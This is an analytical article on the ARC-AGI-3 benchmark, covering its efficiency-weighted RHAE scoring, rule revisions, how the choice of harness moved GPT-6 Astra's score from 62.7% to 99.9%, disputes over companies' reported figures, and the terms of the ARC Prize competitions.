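$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An unfinished level scores 0. An agent that matches the baseline scores 1, one that takes twice as many actions scores 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many scores 0.01.

The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, with weight 1 for level 1, weight 2 for level 2 and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished. For a game with n levels, of which the agent finishes the first k, the score is

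$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

RHAE is the plain average of the game scores, so each of the 55 semi-private games is worth about 1.8 points, however many levels it has.

Here is an invented game with five levels, one fewer than the shortest real games:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
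|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 7.03 |

The game score is 7.03/15, or 46.9%. The agent loses 33 percentage points for not finishing the last level, 15 for slow play on level 3, and 5 for the five extra moves on level 2. If the Foundation did not square the ratio h/a, the agent would get 54%. If it gave full credit for every finished level, with the same weights, the agent would get 66.7%, which is also the most it could get under the actual rule without finishing the last level.

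### The reasons for the rule, and what they cost

The Foundation compares actions level by level because the longest levels would dominate a total for the whole game. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so a little waste on level 6 would hide performance on level 1.

The general idea comes from robot navigation, where a measure called Success weighted by Path Length multiplies success by the ratio of the shortest route to the route taken. The Foundation added the squaring. With a plain ratio, an agent that needs twice as many moves as a person would still score 50%, which the Foundation thought rewarded brute force too generously. But squaring bunches the scores of weak agents near the bottom of the scale. Agents that need five and ten times as many moves as a person score 4% and 1%, though they are very different players. Squaring also magnifies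 any error in the human baseline.

The cap of 1.15 keeps a shortcut on one level from dominating a game's score. If people need 20 actions and an agent finds a trick that takes two, the ratio is 10 and its square is 100, which would outweigh the rest of the game. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses RHAE for a separate set of puzzles with hidden rules and reports scores with and without the caps. Over the first five levels of each game, with the caps, Claude Fable 5 led with 36.4 and GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 29.8. Without the caps, GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 224.1 and Fable 5 scored 156.3, although neither model finished a quarter of the benchmark's levels.

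RHAE can't show by how much an agent outplays people. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness that works from images of the game, lists total actions beside RHAE because runs with the same score can differ in efficiency.

Later levels count for more because an agent may finish an early one by luck, and only later ones require a full understanding of the game. In a seven-level game such as ls20, the tutorial is worth 3.6% of the game's score and the last level 25%. But fewer people reach the late levels, so the levels with the most weight have the least reliable baselines. In two of the 25 public games, only two people finished the last level, and the one who used more moves set the baseline.

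Testing one model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level. The April 2026 paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished at that pace earns at most 4% of its weight. But a stopped agent also loses the points it could have earned on later levels. Suppose an agent plays a seven-level game at human speed except on level 3, where it needs six times the baseline. It would score 89.6% without the cutoff, but scores 10.7% with it. ARC Prize reported in September 2026 that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics, so a model that is slow to understand one level might still play the next ones well.

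### How the rules changed after launch

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the squaring and the level weights to 9 March, 16 days before launch. At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 1, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The changelog dates the switch to the median player and the higher cap of 1.15 to 14 April, when the Foundation also released new versions of 15 of the public games.

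ARC Prize gave two reasons. First, on at least one level, an early choice that the player could not judge in advance ruled out the shortest solution, so scores against a very tight baseline depended partly on luck. Second, a person could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%, because good play elsewhere could not make up for the slow level.

The new baseline is much easier to match. Suppose ten people finish a level in 18, 20, 22, 24, 26, 30, 34, 38, 44 and 60 actions. The second-best player takes 20, and the upper-median player, in sixth place, takes 30. An agent that takes 30 would have scored 44% on the level in March and scores 100% now. The change made no difference on levels that only two or three people finished, because the second-best player is also the upper-median player. By ARC Prize's counts, only two or three people finished the last level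 in five of the 25 public games.

The scores that the Foundation gives for the models available at launch also changed between March and April:

| Model | Score in March coverage | Score in the April paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The 0.5% people usually quote for the best model at launch is therefore the later figure. In March, Gemini led and Opus scored half as much.

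The new rules can't fully explain the score changes. Neither rule change can lower a score, since the upper-median player never used fewer actions than the second-best, yet GPT-5.4's score fell. An agent that finishes no levels scores zero under either set of rules, yet Grok's score rose from 0.00%. ARC Prize put the net effect of the new rules at about half a point for people and AI alike, but none of these four models gained that much. The Foundation probably reran the models, tested them on revised games, or both.

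The change matters more for systems with higher scores. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) found that human action counts rose by an average of 15.8% per game in the 15 games that the Foundation republished. On a level where an agent is slower than people, a baseline 15.8% higher raises the score by about a third, because 1.158 squared is 1.34. The paper's agent, DreamTeam, scored 38.06% on the public games under the new rules. The paper compares this with the 36.08% in Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a launch-day result under the old rules. The revision alone could account for that two-point lead.

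### A mistake in the printed formula

The April paper prints the level score differently from the formula above. It applies the limit first and squares afterwards:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

This gives a maximum of 1.15 squared, or 132%, but the same paper's text puts the maximum at 115%. ARC Prize's current documentation squares first and then limits the result to 1.15. *OPINE-World* (2026) gives the same order and says the official scorecards use it, and *VISTA*, which used the official scorer, agrees. The printed formula is almost certainly a mistake. The order made no difference when the limit was 1.0, because 1 squared is 1, and somebody probably changed the limit to 1.15 without noticing that the order now mattered.

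The order affects how many extra actions an agent can make up for. If an agent finishes all five levels of the invented game above and earns the maximum on the first four, it can take up to 59 actions on the last level and still score 100% under the actual rule, compared with 83 under the printed formula. The human baseline for that level is 50.

So an agent can get a perfect score without matching people on every level, although ARC Prize said otherwise when it announced the change. Ning and colleagues explain that fast play on one level can offset slow play on another, but not an unsolved level. It also can't offset anything in another game, because no game can score more than 100%.

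### Objections to the score

An agent can solve many levels and still get a low RHAE. Symbolica's agent finished 113 of the 182 levels it could play (62%) and won seven of the 25 games, but scored 36.08%. Very low scores are also ambiguous. An agent scores about 0.25% if all it does is finish the tutorial at human speed in one seven-level game out of fourteen. It gets nearly the same score if it finishes only the tutorial in every game but takes almost four times as many moves as a person.

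ARC Prize replies that a score based only on completion would show that an agent finished the games, but not how efficiently it learned to. The preview competition, where ranking by finished levels favoured persistence, supports this. That is a reason to measure efficiency, but it doesn't require combining efficiency and completion into one number. Publishing the number of finished levels beside RHAE, as Symbolica did, answers most of the objection.

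The score counts actions but not thinking, which may also seem unfair. The Foundation answers that the two measure different things. The number of actions shows how much experience of a game the player needed, and the leaderboard reports the cost of computing separately. This fits Chollet's 2019 definition, which also counted experience and left out computation. It is less convincing as a defence of the human baseline, because the testers' pay rewarded quick play but not using fewer moves. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels in one of its test conditions, but some of that advantage probably reflects how much longer a model can think before it moves.

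In *momom2's shortform*, forum user momom2 objects that the Foundation chose its metrics to guarantee high scores for people and punish anything less than human performance, making RHAE close to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches the best person. The yes-or-no description goes too far, because the baseline is the median finisher and an agent that needs one and a half times as many moves still gets 44%. But momom2 is right that the 100% the Foundation reports for people is not a score on the same scale as an agent's. Using the charts in the April paper and some help from Claude, momom2 estimated that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

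The published results support this. ARC Prize lists how far every tester got in five of the public games. If those testers had been perfectly efficient on each level they finished, they would have averaged about 67%. Their real average must be lower, because roughly half the people who finish a level take more moves than its baseline. Five games are a small sample, and people who quit early might have got further with more time. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists ARC Prize's own program for replaying human moves at 95.3% on the public games, whereas the April paper gives it 100%.

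These percentages also aren't comparable with scores on the first two versions, as The Decoder pointed out at launch. The human figures are defined differently too. The 98% for ARC-AGI-1 was the score of one person who tried all 100 private tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, while the 100% for the later versions is not any one person's score. A system that scores 44% on ARC-AGI-2 has failed more than half of the puzzles, but an agent could win every game in ARC-AGI-3 and still score 44% if it took one and a half times as many actions as the baseline on every level.

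## Why one model can score 63% or 99.9% on the same games

RHAE counts moves, and the number a model needs depends partly on how much it remembers from one move to the next, which the harness controls. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with one harness and 99.9% with another. The Foundation had no plans for a second harness when it launched the benchmark.

### The launch policy

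The Foundation wanted its official scores to show how a model handles tasks nobody has prepared it for. *ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds of preparation that would undermine this. A developer could build a system for particular public games, or for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on similar games or writing strategies for them into its harness. So every model got the same five-sentence prompt and no tools. The paper says official scores use no harness, meaning that the program that sends the grids and collects the moves gives no help with the game.

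The prompt ends with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The model therefore lost any reasoning it left out of its reply, which mattered a great deal.

The Foundation based this policy partly on an experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses but showed them only three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then ran the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On bp35 it scored 0% either way.

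Opus 4.6 scored 97.1%, so it could read grids sent as numbers and answer in the required format, and something else was holding it back. The Foundation also concluded, on weaker evidence, that harnesses engineered around known games don't carry over to new ones. Only two of 14 human testers finished bp35, so a failure there may be poor evidence about the harness. ARC Prize's community leaderboard, which lists results submitted by outside developers, has an entry by Alexis Fox and three colleagues that appears to be the Duke harness. It scored 50.2% on the 25 public games. Perfect play on the three games the researchers had seen would give only 12%, so the harness must have helped on many others, unless its developers adapted it after seeing them.

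### From 0.5% to 30% in four months

No commercial model scored above 0.5% at launch. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The GPT-5.5 run cost about $10,000, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

To find out why the models failed, the Foundation reviewed 160 recordings of their play on the public games. Staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, coding agents compared the models' reasoning with it, and a person checked the findings. Three kinds of error appeared repeatedly.

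The most common failure was to notice what a key did without working out what it was for. In cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had seen one key turn the container and another pour paint, but it never worked out how to combine them to reproduce the pattern.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 misidentified ls20, the game with the symbol and the refuelling places, as Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. It then used its moves to test things that only make sense in Breakout.

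Finally, a model could win a level while misunderstanding the game, then carry the mistake into the next level. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, when the game is about pushing and matching shapes. The first level was forgiving enough for the mistake not to matter, but on the second the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

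ARC Prize thought Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and stuck to it when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but then went back to considering Tetris, Frogger or Pong. ARC Prize thought this was because GPT-5.5 had difficulty compressing what it saw into a theory. But a model that lost its reasoning after every move would behave in much the same way, and OpenAI later found that the harness was causing this loss in its next model. The GPT-5.5 recordings are also imperfect evidence because the model didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize had to use a separate mode that prompted it to explain itself.

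Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.8, raised the record to about 1.5% and cost about $10,000 to test, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Around the same time, the Foundation changed its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, after noticing that GPT and Gemini models responded to the original wording differently from the others. Scores before and after the change are therefore not strictly comparable, though the change can't have mattered much because every score was below 2%.

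Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July.

### The two settings OpenAI changed

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, the version that scored 7.78%, did so badly. The same model had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a full-length video game, using only images of the screen. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) traced much of the trouble to what the Foundation's harness kept and discarded.

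A reasoning model produces private reasoning and then a reply. On each turn, the harness sent Sol the current grid and a record of earlier grids and replies. Sol reasoned, often at length, and replied with a move and a brief note. The harness kept the reply and discarded the reasoning. The next turn's input showed which key Sol had pressed, but not the idea it had been testing or the alternatives it had ruled out, so Sol had to interpret the game again before every move.

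The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 grids, which covered fewer moves in games that send several frames per move. In the *Schema* experiments, an agent that planned well still needed 65 moves for level 5 of ls20. If a model had played that level under the Foundation's harness, its first experiments there would have been deleted before it finished, and the tutorial long before that.

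OpenAI made one change for each problem. It ran Sol through the Responses API, its current interface for developers' programs, which keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation if the program passes along the previous response's identifier. It also turned on compaction, which replaces an overlong conversation with a summary, so the model loses detail but keeps the main points of what it has learned. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, use both settings, and OpenAI says it trains its models to work this way.

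With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also produced about a sixth as much text, which makes sense because it no longer had to work out the game again at every turn. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the Foundation's leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's recordings that the average human tester, playing for the first time, would score 48% on the public games, about ten points more than Sol.

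News coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Sol's score is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the semi-private ones, which seem to be harder for models. Under the Foundation's harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% and about 1.5%. If Sol's two scores kept the same ratio with the new settings, it would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, behind Opus 5. That estimate is crude, but the published figures don't show that Sol was ahead.

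The comparison may also have been unfair to OpenAI. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the Foundation tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features already available in Anthropic's. If it did, some of Opus 5's lead came from the difference in interfaces.

Chollet responded by accepting general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every paying developer could use. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings created "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

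### Perfect scores on the public games

By the end of July several outside developers had already reported nearly perfect scores on the public games. ARC Prize's community leaderboard includes these entries:

| Entry | Date | Score on the public games | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, adapted by the Foundation | 15 May | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| NOOA, from NVIDIA | 9 July | 85.1% | $332 |
| baseline1 | 15 July | 99.0% | $400 |
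| Retrodict | 19 July | 99.9% | $654 |
| Tycho | 29 July | 100.0% | $2,986 |

The three best entries have a model write down the rules of a game, in most cases as a program, and test them against the moves already recorded. The *Schema* harness, which is not on the leaderboard, works similarly. An agent that checks its theory this way is less likely to repeat Opus 4.7's mistake in ka59, where the model kept a wrong theory because nothing tested it before the next level.

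The Foundation doesn't count any of these scores as official. Developers report their own scores, and ARC Prize verifies them only in extraordinary cases. The larger problem is that a developer who has watched an agent fail on a public game can hardly avoid designing the agent's next version with that game in mind.

OpenClaw scored 5.2% in May, so giving a model memory and the ability to run code wasn't enough to solve the games. Later entries scored far higher, but the leaderboard doesn't separate the effects of better harnesses, better models and familiarity with the 25 games.

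The same caution applies to the claim in The Next Web's article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that an Nvidia harness took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The 30.2% is for the semi-private games, and outside developers can normally run their harnesses only on the public ones, so the two results almost certainly come from different sets of games.

### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

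When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on the 55 semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only the model's own notes, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the two features OpenAI had recommended in July. The Foundation ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

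| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

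Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and the highest reasoning effort. The effort setting made little difference with the Provider Adapter, but it changed the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness.

The highest effort setting was the cheapest under both harnesses, although more effort usually costs more. The highest setting was probably cheaper because a model that thinks harder before each move makes fewer moves, and each move costs money because the model has to reread the record. In the 167 cases where Astra solved the same game at the same effort with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs took less than a third as long as the other runs and used about half as many tokens.

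With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but the prompt suggests a possible reason. With reasoning switched off, a model must think in its visible reply, and the harness carries the whole reply forward. At low effort, some of that thinking becomes private, and the harness discards it.

Preserving private reasoning can't fully explain the difference between the harnesses. With no reasoning effort there should be little of it to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Keeping a usable history of the game seems to have helped Astra at least as much as keeping its private reasoning.

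ARC Prize's best figure for each condition comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The 1.3-point gap between the high and max settings under the Provider Adapter is less than one game out of 55. TNW noticed that Chollet gave the Standard result as 66% in a post, but the published table lists 62.7%.

In the Provider Adapter run at max effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. About half the people who finish a level match or beat its baseline, but very few would do so on almost every level.

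Astra was still much more expensive than a person, at about $342 per game in its best run. ARC Prize puts the cost of human testers at $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game finished. If people finish the hidden games as often as the public ones, which is 42% of the time, that comes to about $35 per finished game, or a tenth of Astra's cost. ARC Prize also calculates that the electricity to power a tester's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, but that greatly understates the cost of hiring a person. Every run in the table cost more than the $10,000 limit for the ARC Prize leaderboard.

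### What Astra wrote down

In the Standard runs, a model can keep only its own notes. Astra wrote them in a compact shorthand of its own, which ARC Prize compares to algebra. In the game s5i5, for instance, a note to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and shorten the first to 1 fits on one short line. Another line lists the screen coordinates of the button for each operation, so Astra didn't have to find the buttons again.

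In wa30, the game in which an earlier agent won a level on a mistaken theory about pushable boxes, Astra wrote the note "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It records the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction it faces. The note is much shorter than the full 4,096-cell grid and contains what the next move depends on. It also shows that Astra had worked out which features of the grid mattered, since a player who thought the game was about pushing boxes would have had no reason to record what it was carrying.

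ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise compared with similar notes from other models, but Astra's notes were not enough to match the Provider Adapter. A short note helps only if the model knew when writing it what would matter later, and the rules of these games change from level to level.

### The figures in OpenAI's announcement

A table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. OpenAI says in a footnote that it ran Astra with a harness that "changes two settings" and that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. This is true, but Sol's 7.8% came from a test without those settings. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat.

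Under the same conditions, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, an eightfold increase in two months. With both settings on, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol 38.3%, but Sol's score is for the public games, so the two are not directly comparable. Astra was far ahead either way, so OpenAI had no need to mix the conditions.

TNW's summary also says that OpenAI "revised five published metrics after launch". This refers to edits OpenAI made to its own announcement, not to any change in ARC-AGI-3, its scoring rules or ARC Prize's results. Forlini found the edits by comparing archived copies of the page (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). For example, OpenAI changed the share of false answers on one of its own tests from 4.2% to 2% and back, and changed the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics test from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said it was correcting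 the figures to give its best estimate of each model's performance.

The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, but Forlini found 99.99% in the published version. OpenAI probably replaced one run with a better one, since its announcement says that it reports the highest score at any effort. In ARC Prize's table, Astra scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter at max effort and 99.9% at high effort. Whether the right figure is 99.9%, ARC Prize's later 99.95% or 99.99%, the difference is at most about a twentieth of one game.

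Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that companies can improve their marketing by rerunning tests under different conditions, a practice called "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, thought late changes were normal but wanted companies to say what had changed. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI gained 1.3 points by choosing the best effort setting instead of the max setting and about 37 points by choosing the harness, so readers most needed to know about the harness.

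### Later models

Since September the Foundation has promised to publish and label both results for each evaluation. But its ARC Prize results page gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. Faisal reports scores by harness from the Foundation's 4 December announcement. The results page's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match the Provider Adapter figures, so its 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is probably a Provider Adapter score too.

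| Model | Date of result | Provider Adapter | Standard | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% | 62.7% | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 97.5% | 49.8% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 97.7% (probably) | 81.2% | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% | 70.3% | 30 |

The four models score within three points of each other with the Provider Adapter, but their scores span 31 points with the Standard harness, where Fable 5.2 is first. Fable 5.2 may be better at deciding what to write down, or may do more of its thinking where the harness can keep it. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

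Smaller models still do badly. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.1%, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, at 5.8%. Scores in the middle are harder to interpret without knowing the harness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% in September, which is well behind the leaders if it used the Provider Adapter but ahead of GPT-6 Astra if it used the Standard harness.

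### Which harness gives the fairer score

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it treats every company alike. The harness gives the model all the information needed to solve a game and lets it decide what to remember, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under those conditions. The model's notes are also visible, so anyone can read how it won a public game. With the Provider Adapter, even ARC Prize can't read part of the model's memory, and a difference between two companies' models may come from how well each company built its summarising feature.

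The case for the Provider Adapter is that removing a model's reasoning after each move, even if the harness does it to every model, hurts some models more than others. Models trained to think privately and rely on those thoughts later lose more than models that write their thinking in the reply. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember why they had pressed the last key. OpenAI also argues that tests should match the way people use the models.

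The Foundation's launch policy is closer to OpenAI's position than it appears. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that companies would build the best general ideas from harness research into the services they sell, and said the official leaderboard would test models served through general-purpose interfaces. Preserved reasoning and compaction fit that description. The policy excluded help designed for ARC-AGI-3, but neither feature is specific to the games.

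The Provider Adapter is the fairer test for comparing a model with a person, because it lets the model keep something like a person's continuous memory. The Standard harness is useful for the narrower purpose of testing how well a model copes when it has to choose in advance what to remember. It should not be used as the main ranking of how well models learn new games, because the order depends too much on whether a model happens to think in its private reasoning or in its reply.

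The Provider Adapter depends on trust. Anyone can check whether a feature is available to all developers, as Chollet requires, but only the company knows whether it developed that feature with ARC-AGI-3 in mind. The Foundation has always had a version of this problem, because a model tested through its maker's servers could use tools that testers can't see.

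## What the prize rules pay for

GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 earned OpenAI no prize money. The research group Tufa Labs won the $40,000 first prize in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. The Foundation pays only entrants whose programs run offline on a modest machine and who let anyone copy their code.

The money on offer has grown a hundredfold since the $20,000 contest of 2020, which *What is ARC?* (2023) describes.

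| Competition | Money offered | Score needed for the grand prize | Teams | Paid out | Grand prize left unclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, 2020 | $20,000 | No grand prize | 913 | – | – |
| ARCathon, 2022 | – | – | 118 | – | – |
| ARCathon, 2023 | – | – | Over 265 | – | – |
| ARC Prize 2024 | More than $1 million | 85% on ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | More than $125,000 | $600,000 |
| ARC Prize 2025 | $1 million | 85% on ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | $137,500 | $700,000 |
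| ARC Prize 2026 | $2 million | 100% on ARC-AGI-3; no fixed score on ARC-AGI-2 | 8,466 | Nearly $1 million | $700,000 (ARC-AGI-3) |

ARC Prize's history of the contests gives no prize amounts for the ARCathons. It puts the 2025 pool at more than $725,000, but the 2025 competition page lists prizes worth $1 million. The prizes named for 2024 add up to $725,000, so the history's 2025 figure was probably copied from 2024. The $137,500 for 2025 is the sum of the awards in ARC Prize's results. The 2026 figures for teams and payouts come from Faisal, and the total of 8,466 teams may count a team twice if it entered both competitions.

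### A fixed score, and what happens when nobody reaches it

The 85% threshold is close to the only rough estimate of human performance available in 2024. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* cites a 2021 study at New York University in which about 84% of online workers solved each of 40 training tasks. The Foundation kept the 85% threshold for ARC-AGI-2, where the average person probably scores between half and two-thirds, so the threshold became much harder to reach.

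A prize for reaching a fixed score pays nothing for partial progress. The 2025 winner scored 24%. At that level, the $700,000 prize for reaching 85% mostly attracts attention and gives a team little reason to choose one method over another.

The Foundation set the threshold for ARC-AGI-3 at 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. An entry can't score above 100% on any game, so one that leaves a single level unfinished in the hidden games wins none of the $700,000. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in September would have fallen short.

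The Foundation carries unclaimed grand prizes over to the next year. It raised the unclaimed $600,000 from 2024 to $700,000 for 2025, and the ARC-AGI-3 prize continues in the next competition. Rollover keeps a large prize available to entrants, but it also lets the Foundation advertise much of the same money again. Over 2024 and 2025 it offered more than $2 million and paid out a little over $262,500. Rollover might also tempt a team close to the threshold to keep its method secret for another year, which makes the smaller yearly prizes more important.

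### The 2026 terms

The 2026 prize money was $850,000 for ARC-AGI-3, $700,000 for ARC-AGI-2 and $450,000 for papers. The Foundation changed the ARC-AGI-2 terms after launch. The table compares ARC Prize's early version of the terms with the later one in its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

| ARC-AGI-2 prize | March 2026 | By June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | $425,000 | $75,000 |
| Other places | $75,000 over four places | $200,000 over seven places |
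| Best write-up (the new grand prize) | – | $275,000 |
| Bonus at 85% | $200,000 | $150,000 |

Under the March terms, the highest scorer would have received the $425,000 only after an interview and a check on "solution type". The Foundation evidently didn't want to pay that much for any method that came first, but it hadn't told entrants which types would qualify. The later terms dealt with this by paying less for the score and giving $275,000 to the best write-up, which judges mark on six criteria.

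Both versions promised the bonus to the first eligible entry to reach 85%. Faisal reports that four teams shared $150,000. That amount matches the later version, but splitting it does not fit the word "first". The word was always hard to apply, because entrants get their official private scores only after the competition closes. The Foundation had planned to divide the 2025 grand prize among up to five teams, and its rules let it give more or fewer awards than announced, so it was allowed to split the bonus.

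The later terms also fit what Yi-Chia Chen received, roughly $450,000 according to Faisal. Under them, first place on ARC-AGI-2 was worth $75,000, the grand prize $275,000, a quarter of the bonus $37,500, and second place on ARC-AGI-3 $15,000. These add up to $402,500, and paper awards could account for the rest. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that Chen won the grand prize. Without it, Chen would have needed more than $320,000 from paper awards, which is implausible. Under the March terms, with the bonus shared in the same way, Chen would have received $490,000 before any paper award.

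The total is consistent too. If the Foundation paid every non-discretionary prize except the ARC-AGI-3 grand prize, it spent $925,000. A total of "nearly $1 million" then leaves less than $75,000 for the discretionary part of the paper prize money, which was worth up to $375,000. So probably at least about $300,000 went unspent, in addition to the $700,000.

If the 2025 terms had still applied, the four teams above 85% would have shared $700,000, or $175,000 each if split equally. Under the 2026 terms, the fourth-place team got $35,000 for its rank and $37,500 from the bonus, plus any paper prizes it won.

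### Ranked scores, papers and early publication

Prizes for the highest scores guarantee that some team gets paid every year. They reward a small lead as much as a large one, however a team gets it. In 2024, ARC Prize listed the second and third teams at 40% each and paid them $10,000 and $5,000. Teams can sensibly compete for such prizes by combining existing solvers or adjusting one until it solves another puzzle, while a new method that starts ten points behind earns nothing.

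The paper awards are meant for that kind of work. A paper must come with a working competition entry, but the entry need not score well. Judges mark six qualities from 0 to 5 and average them:

| Criterion | What the judges ask |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well did the entry score? |
| Universality | Would the method work beyond the competition? |
| Progress | Does it make it likelier that anyone will reach 85%? |
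| Theory | Does the paper explain why the method works? |
| Completeness | Does it cover the whole entry? |
| Novelty | How new is it compared with public research? |

A paper that scores 1 for accuracy and 4 on each of the other five criteria averages 3.5, which beats the 3.33 average of a paper that scores 5 for accuracy and 3 on the rest. In 2025 the $50,000 first prize for papers went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a tiny network that scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In the competition for highest score, 8% would have earned about fourth place and $5,000.

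For 2026, ARC Prize added a discretionary pool of $375,000 to its Paper Prize for papers averaging above 4.5 out of 5. The threshold is harder for unconventional work to meet than it looks, because a paper needs more than 27 of the 30 points. An entry with 2 for accuracy fails even with full marks for everything else. The Foundation doesn't publish the judges' marks, so outsiders can't check how the judges weigh novelty against score. The "progress" criterion still refers to 85%, which isn't the target for ARC-AGI-3.

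The milestone prizes, new in 2026, encourage teams to publish early. Under the other prizes, a team that finds something useful in spring has a strong incentive to hide it until November, while its rivals spend the summer rediscovering it. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation therefore paid $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500 to the three best teams that had published their solutions by 30 June, and offered the same amounts again for 30 September.

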